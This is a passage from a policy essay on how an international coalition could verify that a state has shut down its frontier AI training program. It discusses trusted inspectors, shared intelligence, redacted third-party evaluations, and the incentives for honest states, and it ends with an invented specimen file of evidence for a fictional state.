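Both rules need **an inspectorate that both sides trust**. Kelley's last lesson is that credibility depends on the inspectors' integrity, but integrity may not be enough. When the Security Council discussed the Syrian finds in June 2026, Britain called them further proof of Assad's deception, and Russia's delegate replied that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself", according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Russia had been Assad's ally, so the accusation may reflect Russia's loyalties more than the inspectors' conduct. A coalition can't make a hostile member trust the inspectors, but it can let that member put its own people on the team, so that it has to dispute what the team saw and not just who employed the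 inspectors.

With AI, a government may leave the policing of its companies to its own regulator, so the coalition has to check the regulator too. Koopmanschap and Barten say their survey of methods doesn't cover how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement.

**Shared intelligence** helps inspectors decide where to look. In Syria, the list of extra locations was four times as long as the declaration. Governments hesitate to share because a tip can reveal a source, and inspectors have reason to be wary of tips from governments that want a particular answer. Inspectors could record how each government's tips turned out. A member whose tips had led to 30 empty buildings would then find it harder to delay closure with another tip.

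Intelligence agencies will also be better at finding buildings than at working out what goes on inside them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider spying and satellites of limited use for checking rules about computation, because one state can't reliably learn the details of another's computing without the other state's help.

Finally, **monitoring that continues after acceptance** makes a wrong acceptance less harmful, as the rival's figures showed. An honest state may object to being monitored after it has been cleared. The burden should therefore shrink on a published schedule, for example from monthly visits to yearly ones, but inspectors should keep using their right to make surprise visits. The IAEA has the right to demand "special inspections" of suspicious sites. Kelley thinks it has in practice forfeited that right by barely using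 it in some 50 years, apart from minor exceptions in Romania and North Korea. Demanding one now would amount to an accusation and could start a crisis. If a lottery picked a few sites every year, a visit would not imply an accusation.

### Why an honest state might still refuse

Even an honest state has military and commercial secrets that inspectors might expose, so the openness that would prove its compliance is also believed to make it less secure. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and see it as the central political problem for some AI agreements.

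The coalition needs a minimum amount of access before it can accept that the program has ended, and there is a maximum the state can tolerate before inspection becomes more dangerous to it than refusal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible, even if the state is honest and both sides would prefer the program closed. Better technology can lower the minimum by getting more evidence out of less access.

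Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data center computations today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. States would need specialized verification hardware in data centers and a shared facility, checked by both sides, that could process secret data without revealing it. The forecast is encouraging because the researchers already assume that developers can train models across many scattered sites with little loss and that militaries use AI for sensitive work, which would make verification harder. However, it depends on hardware that someone still has to build and install.

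The same assessment rates agreements to pool resources much higher, as already verifiable. A state closing its program might therefore give some of its chips to the joint project, where other members could see them in use. This would leave the state with fewer chips of its own, but it would prove nothing about the ones it kept.

Refusal can be rational even without any secrets. Suppose that acceptance by the coalition is worth 10 to an honest state and that inspection costs it 3. Suppose also that giving up the program adds a 5 percent chance of an attack that would cost it 100. If the state expects a 70 percent chance of being accepted, closing is worth:

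**0.7 × 10 − 3 − 0.05 × 100 = −1**

So the state keeps its program. The result would be +2 if the coalition guaranteed acceptance to any honest state that met the criteria, or if it left acceptance uncertain but cut the added risk of attack to 2 percent. Less intrusive inspection that subtracted only 1 would bring the result to +1. More inspection, the usual response to doubt, would make the result more negative.

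### What can the coalition promise a disarmed state?

Reducing the risk of attack is the hardest of these. Other governments cite Gaddafi's fall, but Ukraine may be the more troubling example. It gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia promised in 1994 to respect its borders. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. A promise by the strongest members not to attack gives little protection if nobody can make them keep it, and Forethought's promise not to use AI against a non-member's sovereignty has this weakness. The state relying on that promise would have stopped building its own models, while the members would have the most capable ones in the world.

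Promises about money are easier to secure. The coalition could place the state's share of equity with a neutral trustee before the state destroys anything, and release it in stages as the state finishes each agreed step. If the shares were released automatically unless two thirds of the votes blocked it, one or two hostile members could not hold them back.

A right to leave also gives the state some protection, because it can resume training after giving notice if the coalition breaks its side of the bargain. Finke argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement when it is too hard to leave legally, and proposes four months' notice because the fastest frontier data center so far took around four months to build. MIRI proposes twelve in its draft. For a closed program, the notice period matters less than the restart time. Others also may not respect a legal exit. The United Nations,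 for example, doesn't recognize North Korea's announced withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

The same right raises *A* for the members, because a state could legally restart its program. They may accept that if the right leads more states to close their programs.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

One way around the tradeoff is to let a few trusted people see everything and publish only their conclusions. Anthropic is trying this with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Anthropic has instead begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's.

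METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it aimed to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some of the redacted evidence was hard even to describe without revealing it.

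A reader therefore knows what METR concluded and roughly how much is missing, but can't check the reasoning. This matters more because, according to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were quite uncertain about it.

There is some reason to trust the result anyway. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator captured by its host would be less likely to publish such a disagreement.

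The formula for belief can account for secondhand evidence. Suppose inspectors with full access would miss a program 10 percent of the time. Suppose also that a member without access to the evidence sees a 20 percent chance that the state has fooled or captured the inspectors, in which case they would always miss it. For that member, the miss rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28 percent. If it first put the chance of a hidden program at 30 percent, and honest states always pass, a clean report lowers that to about 11 percent. For a member that trusted the inspectors completely, it would fall to about 4 percent.

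Beijing would be unlikely to accept even a careful American nonprofit's word about an American program. But a coalition could borrow the useful parts of the arrangement, especially the published list of what the inspectors saw and could not discuss, and let each major member choose someone to take part in the inspection. It would have to agree on redaction rules beforehand, because a state closing its program would most want to redact information on compute and training, which is also what its file consists of. Some redactions would benefit everyone, since publishing a closed program's methods would help the next one.

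### A specimen file

Varland is an invented state that has closed its program under an agreement that uses Forethought's limit of 10^27 FLOP. It had acquired the equivalent of 200,000 H100 chips. It shipped 150,000 abroad, kept 40,000 for inference, and showed inspectors 7,000 dead ones. The other 3,000 are missing, but the agreement allows up to 5,000 to be unaccounted for.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Main weakness | What would reopen the case |
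|---|---|---|---|
| Chip ledger with 3,000 chips missing | No hidden site is large enough to pass the limit | Inspectors had to estimate smuggled chips | Records or seizures that push the gap above 5,000 |
| 150,000 chips in guarded storage abroad | The old training sites can't resume work | Says nothing about undeclared chips | A failed count at the storage site |
| Network taps and random reruns at the inference site | The 40,000 remaining chips aren't training | Cover only the traffic that the taps record | More failed reruns than the agreed rate of glitches |
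| Satellite and electricity surveys | No undeclared site above about 10 megawatts | Researchers have hardly studied active concealment, as Koopmanschap and Barten concede | A building with a large, steady load that nobody can explain |
| Training logs with hashes lodged before the closure, power bills and payroll | The account of past work is complete | A log can be old and still false | A model or a training run that the logs don't contain |
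| Staff interviews and a reward for whistleblowers | No secret team exists | A small, loyal team might stay silent | A report with details that inspectors can test |
| Observed deletion of model weights | Varland no longer has its best models | Copies are easy to keep, so this counts for almost nothing | A deleted model turning up in use |
| Statements by members' intelligence services | No member knows of secret purchases | Others can't examine the sources | A new lead, with enough detail for a visit |
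| Yearly estimate of the restart time | The coalition would have time to react | Better algorithms shorten it | An estimate below the agreed minimum |

Smuggled chips in several small buildings, run by a loyal team, could escape the ledger, the satellites and the interviews together, so the coalition shouldn't multiply the nine miss rates as if they were independent. Suppose it settles on a joint miss rate of 5 percent for a program big enough to exceed the limit, and an 80 percent chance that an honest state with Varland's records would pass. If Varland passes, a suspicion of 30 percent falls to 2.6 percent. That is below both the trading partner's limit of 16.7 percent and the rival's limit of 3.8 percent, so both should accept.

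The rival has the smaller margin and should examine most closely the 40,000 chips that Varland kept. If Varland expelled the inspectors and used all of those chips for training, it would need about two years to reach 10^27 FLOP, which leaves time to respond.

The same chips would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 17 hours. The 3,000 missing chips could reach it in ten days, so a gap that is tolerable under Forethought's limit would be a serious anomaly under MIRI's. A coalition using MIRI's limit should refuse until Varland has found the missing chips and given up nearly all of those it kept. Even then, it would have to worry about a few dozen smuggled chips.
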